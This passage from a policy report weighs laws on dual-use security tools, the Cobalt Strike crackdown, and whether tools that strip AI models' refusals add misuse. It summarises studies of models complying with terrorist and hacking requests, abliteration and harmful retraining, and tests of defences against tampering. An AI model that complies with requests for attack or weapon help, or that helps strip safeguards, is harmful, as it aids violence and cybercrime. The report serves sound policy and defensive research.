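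The court also heard from groups that thought the law was doing damage. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, said the law had left companies, researchers and employees very unsure of what was legal. In its view, a program's purpose depends on the situation in which somebody uses it. It added that criminals could still get malware online and from abroad, so the law mostly hindered people working on defence. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, a professional body for computer scientists, argued that malware was indispensable for testing systems and teaching security. The professor said he had to either drop part of his course, which would breach his duties, or risk prosecution.

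All of this came from opponents of the law before the court had ruled, and none of them counted the courses or projects that people gave up. The ruling should have removed much of the fear, but some remained. Almost four years later, a draft amendment to the report of an inquiry by the Bundestag (2013), the lower house of parliament, mentioned continuing uncertainty at security companies and universities. The draft recommended reviewing whether the related offence of unauthorised access hindered people who look for security flaws, so much of the remaining worry may have come from that offence and not from the ban on tools.

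### Britain's test of likely use

Parliament added section 3A to the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* through a 2006 Act. It came into force in Scotland in October 2007 and in the rest of the country a year later. As the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (1990) now stands, a person commits an offence by:

- making, adapting or supplying an article, intending it to be used for a computer crime or to help with one;
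- supplying an article, or offering to, "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way;
- obtaining an article in order to use it for a computer crime, or in order to supply it for one.

Before 2015, the last of these offences applied only to people who meant to supply the article. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

The first and last offences require a criminal aim, so they pose little risk to a security tester who has a client's permission. The middle offence applies even to people who want nobody to commit a crime but believe that somebody probably will, and section 3A has no explicit exception for testing tools.

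The Act doesn't define "likely", which would matter if the Berlin professor taught in Leeds. Suppose he posts nmap on his home page for his students and anyone else who finds it, knowing that a few of them will misuse it. If "likely" refers to any one student's copy, he doesn't believe misuse is likely, because nearly all his students are honest. If it refers to the program on his page, which hundreds of people may download, he firmly believes misuse is likely.

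Prosecutors have guidance on the point. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* tells them that they must prove belief and that suspicion isn't enough. They should look at what the article does and at how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. The guidance contrasts an article that someone sent to a closed and vetted list of security professionals with one that someone posted openly. It also asks whether:

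- somebody developed the article deliberately and for the sole purpose of computer crime;
- it is widely available commercially, through legitimate channels;
- people use it widely for legitimate purposes;
- it has a large number of installations;
- the criminal use differed from what the article was originally for.

The professor would do well on most of these with nmap, which many people use legitimately. He would do worse with a program he had written himself the month before, even if it did the same job, because nobody else would have installed or bought it. The guidance favours established tools, so any tool is at a disadvantage while it is new.

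Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed part of this problem when the first guidance came out. The Computer Crime Research Center reported in January 2008 that he found the guidance generally acceptable but objected to its question about commercial sale, since so much software is free. A reader of Light Blue Touchpaper's *Hacking tool guidance finally appears* asked whether a British website would break the law by hosting BackTrack, a free collection of testing tools. The guidance still includes the question about commercial availability.

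The security company Rapid7 (2021) called the threat to free testing tools one of the Act's most concerning problems, and it was also worried for people who share demonstrations of how an attack works. When the prosecution service updated its guidance in February 2020, the CyberUp Campaign, which wants reform, objected in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020). Guidance can't provide much certainty in any case, because it only covers how prosecutors decide and can later be changed.

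The guidance also lists past sentences, two of which involved attack tools. Lewys Martin pleaded guilty to several offences, including one under section 3A, after attacks meant to knock the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police offline. A teenager called Mudd wrote a program for the same kind of attack, used it himself and sold access to others, who launched 1.7 million attacks. Neither case is like that of a lecturer with a home page, and researchers' fears about section 3A come more from its wording than from these cases.

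That wording could also cover AI models, because an "article" includes any program or data in electronic form, which on a plain reading includes a model's weights. A person who gave someone a stripped model, believing they would probably use it to break into computers, could therefore already be committing an offence. The offence wouldn't cover supplying a model for planning a bombing, since the Act deals only with computer crime. A prosecutor would also struggle to prove what an anonymous uploader believed thousands of strangers would do with a model.

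### British reform up to 2026

Reformers have mostly focused on a different part of the Act. In 2020 the Criminal Law Reform Now Network, a group of academics and lawyers, found the whole Act to be "crying out for reform", according to the University of Birmingham's *UK cyber security legislation 'crying out for reform', new report finds*. But most of the debate since then has been about section 1, the offence of unauthorised access. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman, proposed that ministers review the case for a research defence to that offence, as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) shows.

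The government announced in May 2026 that it would update the Act through a National Security Bill, but it published no draft text at the time, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*. People briefed by officials later said the planned defence would apply only to researchers who scan internet-connected systems, who would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. It would be open only to British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people hold, or 0.4 per cent of the workforce. The government was reportedly worried that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover.

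A defence for scanning wouldn't help someone accused of supplying a tool. If the plan goes ahead as described, the Leeds professor's legal position will stay the same unless prosecutors change their guidance.

The same report gives some idea of the effects of legal uncertainty, although it concerns the Act in general and not section 3A. One researcher, whose company helps the police, had accessed a criminal's network during an investigation. A senior officer told the researcher not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups replied that a company can't get insurance or instruct its staff based on that assurance. Industry bodies said that some British firms already do sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. The claim is plausible because moving the work is easier than waiting for Parliament, though the groups making it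 are campaigning for reform.

The British reforms would also target people directly. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, describes planned court orders that would let the authorities restrict a suspected hacker's activities before there is enough evidence to prosecute. A senior police officer expected them in late 2027 or early 2028. The police would need to know who the suspect is, but nobody would have to decide what a program is for.

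### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, and Fortra bought it in 2020. Companies use it to find out what an intruder could do once inside their network. A tester plants a small program called a beacon on one machine, then uses the beacon to study the network and control it from a distance, which ransomware gangs also want to do.

Fortra vets people who want to buy a licence, and holds buyers to export controls and limits on use. Criminals got round this by stealing older versions and altering them to run without a licence. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* reports that attackers used these cracked copies against the government of Costa Rica and Ireland's health service. It also links the copies to types of ransomware used in more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Groups acting in the interests of Russia, China,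 Vietnam and Iran used cracked copies too. Vetting and export controls may have kept some bad customers away, but they didn't stop people from using stolen copies.

Fortra then joined Microsoft and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare bodies share information about threats. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York gave the three organisations permission to disrupt the servers that criminals were using with the cracked copies. They identified the servers and notified internet providers and national computer emergency teams, who helped take the servers offline. The court action included copyright claims because the criminals had altered and misused Fortra's and Microsoft's code.

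Britain's National Crime Agency also led a three-year investigation into the problem, Operation Morpheus, which ended in July 2024 with a coordinated takedown. Fortra, which took part, says that investigators flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries and that 593 of them went offline. It also says that it and its partners seized more than 200 domains. By early 2025, they were taking down newly detected copies within an average of one week in the United States and two weeks worldwide.

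The best-known figure from the campaign is the 80 per cent fall over two years in unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild". The figure comes from Fortra, which didn't explain how it counted. Fortra is better placed than anyone to recognise a pirated copy of its product, but it also has an interest in showing that it has the problem under control. The count would also fall if criminals got better at hiding, and it measures copies, not attacks. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* and SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years* both reported the fall in copies as a fall in use. The takedown figures make a large fall believable, but they can't confirm its size.

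These figures don't show what the attackers did next. Fortra counted copies of its own product, so a gang that switched to a different tool and kept attacking hospitals would look like a success. Microsoft predicted in 2023 that criminals would have to change their tactics and would try to revive their operations. Measuring how many switched would require comparing the tools that investigators found in ransomware attacks before and after March 2023. If use of other tools rose by about as much as use of Cobalt Strike fell, the campaign would have protected few victims.

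Switching tools may have slowed criminals down or left them with worse tools, at least for a while. They had stolen and cracked a commercial product even though free testing tools had been available for years, so they presumably thought it was better. But this is an inference from what they chose before the campaign, and it gets weaker as the free tools improve.

### Why Fortra could enforce its restrictions

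Fortra owns Cobalt Strike and knows who its customers are, so it could go to court over its copyright and tell stolen copies from licensed ones without having to prove what anyone was doing with them. A ransomware gang may run nearly the same software as a hospital's hired tester, but without the tester's licence.

Investigators could also find the copies. A beacon is useful to an attacker only if it can report to a server on the internet. Fortra and Microsoft found such servers by reverse-engineering the software and studying data from infected networks. Taking one server offline could cut an attacker off from every machine that reported to it.

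They still needed the companies hosting the servers to cooperate. Most did, but 97 of the 690 addresses in the police operation stayed up. The work also has to continue, because criminals can replace the servers they lose. Fortra has automated much of the process and keeps changing the product to defeat the methods people used to crack earlier versions, which it can pay for because it sells the product.

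The publishers of free testing tools such as nmap and BackTrack let anyone download and share them, so there are no unauthorised copies and no obvious way for a publisher to stop criminals from using a tool. Courts can still act against the criminals' servers. Microsoft had been using lawsuits against malware, which has no legitimate vendor, since 2008, long before it worked with Fortra. But if the software on a server is free and legal, someone has to show, one server at a time, that the person running it is committing a crime, and the tool itself stays online whatever the outcome.

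Removal tools are more like nmap than Cobalt Strike. The tool in the Financial Times investigation was free, and a stripped model can run offline on a laptop. A company selling access to a stripped model could vet its buyers, as Fortra does, but anyone it turned away could still download one for free and run it with the right hardware.

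## How much misuse do removal tools make possible that would not happen anyway?

A control on removal tools prevents harm only when it stops people who can't get the same help some other way. Removal tools probably add very little to hacking currently, because some leading open-weight models rarely refuse hacking requests. They probably add more for someone planning violence, particularly with explosives, since ordinary models refuse most requests about those. Nobody has measured how many people misuse stripped models or what they would have done without them, so any overall figure rests on guesses, especially about how many would switch to a substitute.

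### What the tool contributes

Most of what makes a stripped model useful to a criminal comes from its developer. The developer's training gave the model its knowledge and skill, and publishing the weights lets people run it in private, whether or not it has been altered. The removal tool only stops the model from refusing requests.

"Uplift" is the usual word for how much a tool adds to what a person could do without it. A removal tool's uplift can't exceed the value of the answers the model would otherwise have refused to give.

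People may be able to get even those answers without running a removal tool. If they have a model's weights, they can retrain it on harmful examples. Otherwise, they can reword a request until a model answers it, or pick a model that seldom refuses. They can also download a model that someone else has already stripped. Many people who misuse stripped models have probably never run a removal tool, so the tool matters in their case only because someone else used it.

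The substitutes for removal tools have drawbacks. Retraining takes more skill than running a packaged tool. The company behind a hosted chatbot can read the exchange and report it to the police. A permissive model may be less capable than a strict one with its refusals removed. So removal tools add almost nothing to what a competent engineer can do, but they could make a substantial difference to a teenager who would otherwise give up after two refusals.

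### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

The most direct evidence on models' willingness to comply comes from the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, a set of test requests drawn from real terrorist uses of AI. A London nonprofit built it and ran a pilot on 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The testers asked each question once, in English, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Some requests stated a harmful purpose, some gave no purpose, and some claimed to be for research.

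According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the statement that launched the benchmark, 57 per cent of responses were full refusals. Another 15 per cent opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Models complied with 17 per cent of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42 per cent when the testers presented the same requests as research. Two models stripped of their safety behaviors complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

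The 57 per cent includes those two stripped models. If every model was asked roughly the same number of questions, the other 25 refused about 61 per cent of the time.

On these figures, someone willing to lie about their reasons gets an answer a bit less than half the time from a typical model and nearly always from a stripped one. The gap varies a lot by subject. Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. Removal tools could therefore unlock answers to most of the explosives requests, but to only about a third of the others.

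The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse its designers listed (151 in the launch statement) and allowed no follow-up questions. Tech Against Terrorism calls the results a "deliberately conservative floor" and says the real-world risk is higher. That is a fair reading for AI models in general.

The pilot's single-question format, however, probably exaggerates how much removal tools add for a persistent user. A real user who meets a refusal can rephrase the request, invent a better reason or try another model, so ordinary models would answer more than the pilot recorded. The stripped models already answered nearly everything, so persistence would gain little more from them.

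The same nonprofit later tested more than 130 models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five had failed. Under the test's strict standard, a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100.

Anadolu Agency's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, a Turkish summary of the CBS story, reports that a small Meta model scored 97 in its original form and about 3 once its refusals were removed. The agency seems to have misread the three-in-five figure as applying to stripped models, so its other numbers may be unreliable too. If the comparison is right, somebody who had only that model would have got almost no harmful help from it without removal. But few people are limited to one model, and these scores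 mostly measure whether a model will help, whereas safety-gap studies compare how much dangerous capability it shows before and after removal.

### Whether the models beat a search engine

Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, says his team tested the common objection to these warnings, that the information is already on the internet. For each request, the team searched the web for what a competent person would find in a comparable time, then graded the model's answer against it. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material. Nine of them gave accurate, usable instructions.

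Hadley also thinks AI helps a person who is radicalising alone through many small nudges over a long exchange. A model may correct a mistake, improve the reasoning behind a choice of target, talk the person out of a hesitation, or just treat the project as serious. In his view, the objection wrongly assumes that this help comes in one decisive paragraph that enables someone to build a device they otherwise couldn't.

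This is decent evidence against the claim that AI models add nothing to a search engine, although Hadley's organisation designed both the test and the comparison, so an independent repeat would be useful. It is much weaker evidence about removal tools, because only two of the 27 models had their safeguards removed. At least 13 of the 15 models that beat the search engine therefore still had theirs.

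The stripped model in NCITE's demonstration encouraged its user, but ordinary chatbots have done so too. In March 2026 the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published a test of ten popular chatbots in which they posed as 13-year-olds. Eight of the ten helped them plan violent attacks, and one encouraged violence in seven cases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

### Recorded cases

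Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a record of publicly reported terrorist, extremist and mass-violence cases in which someone got practical help from AI. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. Such a link doesn't mean the attack would have failed without AI, and the published totals don't separate stripped models from ordinary ones.

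In the two best-described cases of misuse, people used ordinary AI products and did not need a removal tool. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports an organisation's finding that an Al Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. In Britain, Jaswant Singh Chail used a chatbot "girlfriend" to discuss his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth before police arrested him at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021.

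These cases are a biased sample. Investigators can ask the company behind a hosted chatbot for its records, but when someone runs a stripped model on a laptop, the only evidence is on that laptop, so police would have to seize it and recognise what was on it. Court cases also lag behind events by months or years. The shortage of confirmed cases involving stripped models is therefore only weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

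The evidence is better for ordinary cybercriminals, who discuss their methods on forums. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground, going back over 15 years. They found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Most of those who used AI were already skilled, and most had adopted mainstream products, mainly for routine programming. Beginners found ready-made attack scripts more useful than AI-written code. AI had made the most difference to work that criminals had already automated, such as running social media bots and manipulating search rankings, and to some romance scams.

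Hughes and colleagues conclude that people overstate the role of jailbroken models in teaching hacking, partly because beginners join these forums as much for company as for knowledge. But they also found encouraging signs that the safeguards on mainstream products were limiting new kinds of harm. If those safeguards are holding some criminals back, removing them must be useful to some of those criminals. The study also leaves out organised crime groups and states, and covers early adoption, before the most capable open-weight models of 2026 came out.

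### The sceptics on terrorism

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin make the most developed sceptical case about terrorists in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026). They accept that AI makes propaganda and research on targets faster and cheaper, but they see little evidence that it gives terrorists abilities they didn't have before. Terrorists have mostly preferred cheap, reliable and readily available tools. The Provisional IRA, for instance, controlled many of its bombs with a Swiss pocket timer designed to remind motorists about parking meters.

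Lack of knowledge is often not the main obstacle either. Al-Qaeda put serious resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to show a working capability. No one has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, despite years of official warnings.

Glazzard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers tried to get terrorist-related material out of language models. Simply asking worked almost as often as using specially worded prompts. If that held for current models, refusals would be stopping few people, and removing refusals would enable little extra misuse. But the experiment dates from 2024, and the pilot's 80 per cent refusal rate on explosives suggests that developers have since trained their models better on at least the best-known dangers.

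Hadley agrees with nearly all of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a stripped model is close to an ideal technology for terrorists by the sceptics' own criteria, because it is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and no company can monitor its use or close the user's account.

He is right that a stripped model fits the criteria. But an ordinary chatbot in a browser is simpler, and the Delhi cell apparently used one. An unaltered open-weight model gives the same privacy as a stripped one. The stripped model is better only for someone who cares about being watched, wants something that ordinary models reliably refuse, and can run a model good enough to answer correctly. Some plotters will meet all three conditions, but probably only a small minority.

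Other researchers take positions between these two. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorists will rely on commercial models and open-source tools, and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A Hudson Institute study finds that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens the more likely ones, though small efficiency gains can add up over time. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. None of these findings isolates the effect of removing refusals.

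### Hacking

The evidence on hacking is more precise. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 pieces of software with known flaws. Its 1,290 requests covered three tasks for each piece of software: finding and explaining a flaw, writing a demonstration that triggers it, and writing a working attack.

Security experts rated each demonstration by how much work would remain to turn it into an attack. The main analysis counts the more dangerous demonstrations and all the working attacks as risky, which gives 703 risky requests and 587 safe ones. In about 18 per cent of comparisons, two experts' ratings put the same demonstration in different categories.

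Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones. The three open-weight models each received 1,290 requests, of which one model refused ten, another five and the third none. Saebo and colleagues could check the results of some requests by running them, and in that subset the open-weight models succeeded on 59 to 64 per cent of the risky requests.

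None of these models had its safety behaviors removed. All ten refusals from one model came from the hosting company's filter, which someone running the weights at home wouldn't encounter. So across 3,870 requests to the three open-weight models, removing safety behaviors could have turned at most five refusals into answers.

The closed models' refusals also came mostly from outside the model, with 99.5 per cent due to the providers' filters or their systems for switching suspicious requests to another model. If one of those companies published its model's weights, the published model would not include the filters. It might refuse more often without them, since some filters stopped a request before the model had done much. But these results give no reason to assume that an open-weight model has strong refusals to remove.

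Removal tools may be useful for other computer crime. The test requests were for technical work on known flaws in a sealed environment, with no obviously criminal purpose. The same models may refuse to help someone empty a pensioner's bank account. The tests didn't cover fraud, such as the scam calls that Alice's forum user had in mind. Three models are also a small sample, and other open-weight models may refuse more. Still, removal seems to add almost nothing to these three models' usefulness for finding and exploiting software flaws, the misuse that most resembles the hacking covered by export controls.

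Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same of Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They tested it in July 2026, just before Moonshot published the weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write attacks or break into networks.

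Kimi K3's limited ability was a bigger constraint. The testers had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that takes a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

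A removal tool wouldn't have taken Kimi K3 past step 17, because something other than refusals stopped it. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the test, so a member of the public would have found it harder to get those models to attack anything.

The results are preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. Kimi K3 improved on the previous best open-weight model, which averaged 11 steps. Clark (2026) reports in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models had shrunk that year. As open-weight models improve, a person can do more damage with one. A removal tool's share of that damage will grow only if the newer models also refuse more.

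Removal tools add nothing to a model that was never trained to refuse, so controlling them is worthwhile only if there are open-weight models that refuse. The tools will matter more if developers start to train refusals seriously.

### Side effects of removal

A stripped model may also give worse help than its compliance rate suggests. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared the original and stripped versions of two open-weight models, one from Google and one from Alibaba, on a task unrelated to safety. Each version played the research director of an investment fund and bet on whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over the coming week. Across 18 weeks, the four versions made 21,600 decisions. The original versions never refused, so any difference was a side effect of the stripping.

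The stripped Google model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the stripped Alibaba model 7.4 points more often. Both used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence fell very slightly in the Google model and rose in the Alibaba one. Both still followed instructions almost as well as the originals, so general damage doesn't explain the changes. None of the versions could predict share prices.

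Fafuła also had to discard a whole run because the stripped Google model came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions. Someone who downloads such a model at home may never notice the fault.

It is hard to say what this means for misuse, because the study covers only two models, one maker of stripped versions and one unusual task, and betting on shares differs greatly from planning an attack. A model that expresses less doubt could mislead a beginner who can't tell a good answer from a bad one, causing an attack to fail. But unwarranted optimism could also persuade somebody to go ahead with one. The findings are a reason to treat an 89 or 100 per cent compliance rate as an upper limit on how often a stripped model helps.

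### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the uncertainties combine. Suppose 1,000 people would use a removal tool to do harm, and a control stops 20 per cent of them, or 200, from using it. If 80 per cent of those 200 switch to a substitute, the control prevents misuse by the other 40, or 4 per cent of the original group.

This figure is the number of would-be misusers, multiplied by the share the control stops, multiplied by the share of those who don't switch to another method. The table changes one number at a time. All the figures are invented.

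| Assumption | Stopped from using the tool | Switch to a substitute | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Control stops 5%, not 20% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Control stops 50% | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| 50% switch, not 80% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 99% switch | 200 | 198 | 2 |
| 10,000 would-be misusers, not 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |

The CyberDualEval results suggest that hacking belongs near the 99 per cent row, since a person who lost access to the tool could use a capable model that rarely refuses. For explosives, a rate of 50 per cent or lower is more plausible, because most ordinary models refuse those requests and a careful plotter may not want to keep asking a hosted chatbot. But anyone who can still download a ready-made stripped model has an almost perfect substitute, whatever the subject. A control that covered the tools but left those models available would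 push the rate for every subject towards 99 per cent.

The starting case may undercount the benefit, because a substitute can be worse than the tool. If the 160 people who switch become 10 per cent less effective on average, that is equivalent to stopping another 16 people, for a total of 56.

Counting everyone who gives up when one tool disappears may also overstate the benefit, because these people are probably less determined and less skilled than those who find another way. If they were only a quarter as likely as the average misuser to cause harm, stopping 40 of them would do as much good as stopping 10 average misusers. Some of those who give up on the tool would also commit the same crime without AI.

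The severity of the harm can matter more than any of these adjustments. Suppose the 40 are fraudsters who would each have stolen $5,000. The control prevents $200,000 in theft, which a little extra paperwork for legitimate users could easily outweigh. If each of them instead had a one in 1,000 chance of carrying out a bombing that killed ten people, the control would save 0.4 lives on average. If each had a one in a million chance of releasing a biological weapon that killed 100,000, it would save four lives on average.

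Very unlikely disasters can therefore dominate the total, and their probability is the least certain number in the estimate. If it is one in 100 million instead of one in a million, the four lives saved become 0.04. The sceptics' evidence that terrorists rarely manage to build such weapons supports the lower figure, while improving models are a reason to expect the probability to rise. With either figure, the saving depends on the 40 being as dangerous as everyone else in the group. They may not be, because the few people capable of building such a weapon are also the most capable of finding a substitute.

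## What would defensive research lose?

Governments have to weigh any misuse that a control prevents against the defensive research it would stop or slow. Researchers strip safety behaviors from models to learn what the models could do without safeguards and to test whether new safeguards hold. A control on removal tools or stripped models would mainly affect those two kinds of work, whereas a control on findings or analysis libraries would affect almost all research on refusal. Many defences have followed the 2024 finding, but nobody has shown that any of them stops a determined attacker. Researchers learned how weak many of these defences are by running removal methods against them.

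### What each kind of research needs

At least four kinds of defensive research depend on removing refusals or on the analysis behind it. The table shows what each one needs, and none needs a hosted service.

| Research | Published finding | Analysis library | Removal tool | Stripped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring what a model could do without safeguards | Helpful | Helpful | Yes, or similar code | Yes |
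| Testing whether a safeguard survives tampering | Yes | Helpful | Yes, ideally the one attackers use | Yes, but only during the test |
| Reducing refusals of harmless requests | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Studying how refusal arises | Yes | Yes | No | Often, but only during an experiment |

Researchers who lost access to packaged tools could often write their own. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the original authors' descriptions or code to reproduce the attacks they ran in *INSEP*, a comparison of defences from the bank JPMorgan Chase. This takes time, though, and a home-made version may behave differently from the one criminals download. If a control also covered the descriptions, researchers would have nothing to work from.

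### FAR.AI's safety-gap study

Developers of open-weight models usually test the version they release, with its refusals in place. Those tests are weak evidence of what somebody could do with the model after stripping the refusals. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, set out to measure the difference in a model's dangerous capability before and after its refusals are removed, which they call the safety gap. They found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested stripped versions of their models.

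FAR.AI published software that removes a model's safety behaviors and tests the model before and after. Its summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), notes that a standard set of attacks had already led image-recognition researchers to build more robust systems. FAR.AI hoped its toolkit would do the same for open-weight models.

The most direct test would put realistic dangerous questions to a model and compare its answers with an expert's. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers. They measured two simpler things instead:

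- compliance, or how often the model answered a set of 283 questions about biological weapons;
- accuracy, or how often it got multiple-choice questions on related biology right. These questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them.

Multiplying the share of dangerous questions a model answers by its accuracy in biology gives a score between 0 and 1. A model that answers 90 per cent of the dangerous questions and gets 60 per cent of the biology right scores 0.54. The safety gap is the stripped model's score minus the original model's score.

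The main experiment used five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. The researchers removed refusals by retraining on harmful examples and, separately, by abliteration. The toolkit couldn't handle the largest model on their hardware, so they wrote separate code for it and used only retraining.

Removing refusals barely changed the models' accuracy, which rose with size from about 55 per cent for the smallest model to about 85 per cent for the largest, both before and after removal. But the original models typically answered fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous questions, while the stripped ones answered up to 95 per cent. The original 70-billion-weight model complied much more often than the other originals.

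The safety gap therefore grew with size. If, for example, every stripped model complied 95 per cent of the time, the smallest would score 0.52 and the largest 0.81. Most of the originals scored below 0.05, whatever their size. A developer that tested only the originals could conclude that a very capable model was about as safe as a tiny one.

The increase in knowledge is also larger than the increase in score, because each question has four options and guessing gets a quarter of them right. A model that knew 40 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 55 per cent, while one that knew 80 per cent would score 85 per cent.

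Dombrowski and colleagues list several limits. They tested only two families of models, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, though the gap grew with model size in both. The models had fairly basic safeguards, so the gap might be smaller for models trained to resist tampering. The score also assumes that a model is as good at answering dangerous questions as harmless ones, and it is too high if the model is worse at the dangerous ones.

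The study doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't compare the stripped model with a search engine or with another model that would have answered anyway. The gap can also mislead people who read it as a measure of danger, because a model that never refuses has a gap of zero no matter how dangerous its answers are. The stripped model's score is more informative than the gap for deciding whether to release a model.

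The choice of removal method matters too. Retraining typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while abliteration had little effect on them. A developer that could use only retraining might therefore underestimate what an attacker would end up with. (A trivia test wouldn't pick up the shift towards optimism that Fafuła found in abliterated models.)

FAR.AI's toolkit removes refusals, so a control that covered all software with that function would cover it, even though its purpose is measurement.

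### Testing defences against removal

A developer that wants refusals to survive tampering has to try to remove them. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) propose a defence that plants decoys inside a model, so that somebody trying to remove its refusals removes the decoys instead. The defence takes about two minutes to apply on a single processor, and they claim it matches defences that need hours of retraining.

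The claim holds up well against the standard form of abliteration. After the attack, an undefended Llama 3 model complied with 85 per cent of harmful requests, and the defended one with about 2 per cent. After the use of a freely available removal tool, the defended model complied with 18 per cent and the undefended one with 89 per cent. An attacker who knew about the defence and kept adapting to it reached 65 per cent compliance, even against a version designed to withstand repeated attempts.

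Muhamed and colleagues also tested older defences. Two of these held compliance to 7 and 4 per cent against the standard attack, but against the removal tool it rose to 82 and 85 per cent, nearly as high as with no defence. Anyone who had tested them only against the standard attack would have thought they worked. This is the best argument for letting defenders use the same tools as attackers, because a defence can beat one method and fail against another that does much the same thing.

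Safeguards against retraining have had the same problem. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two safeguards designed to stop people from retraining a model for harm. Nobody had systematically tried simpler attacks on them. Those attacks raised success rates from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent.

Kuo and colleagues then proposed a defence that reduced the success of the simpler attacks by 10 to 20 per cent. By November 2026 Brugere and colleagues had tested it and five other published defences on eight models. They scored each model on how well it resisted five attacks, how useful its answers were and how much general knowledge it kept. The defence from Kuo and colleagues scored worse than no defence on two of the models, and each of the other defences did so on at least one.

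Some of the defences stopped harmful answers mostly by damaging the model. One Llama model gave almost no harmful answers under attack, but it refused 86 per cent of the harmless requests in the test. A researcher who measured only harmful answers would have rated that defence a great success.

Brugere and colleagues' own defence had the best average score on all eight models. It averaged 0.80 overall, compared with 0.47 for the undefended models. They don't claim that it stops every attacker, and they didn't test retraining or an attacker who tailors the removal to the defended model. The result is promising, but the earlier defences also looked promising until others tested them.

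Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did test retraining in *TamperBench*. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, and most of the nine involved retraining. After tampering, every model's worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the researchers counted only attacks that left the model's general ability largely intact. Other researchers had already hardened five of the 21 models. One hardening method lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from about 45 per cent to about 18.

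Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that compared designers' claims about their defences with outside testers' findings. Designers often reported that a defence survived thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful retraining, but the best defences survived only several hundred when other researchers attacked them. Designers may not try hard enough to break their own work, so outside testing is very valuable, and outsiders can't do it without stripping models.

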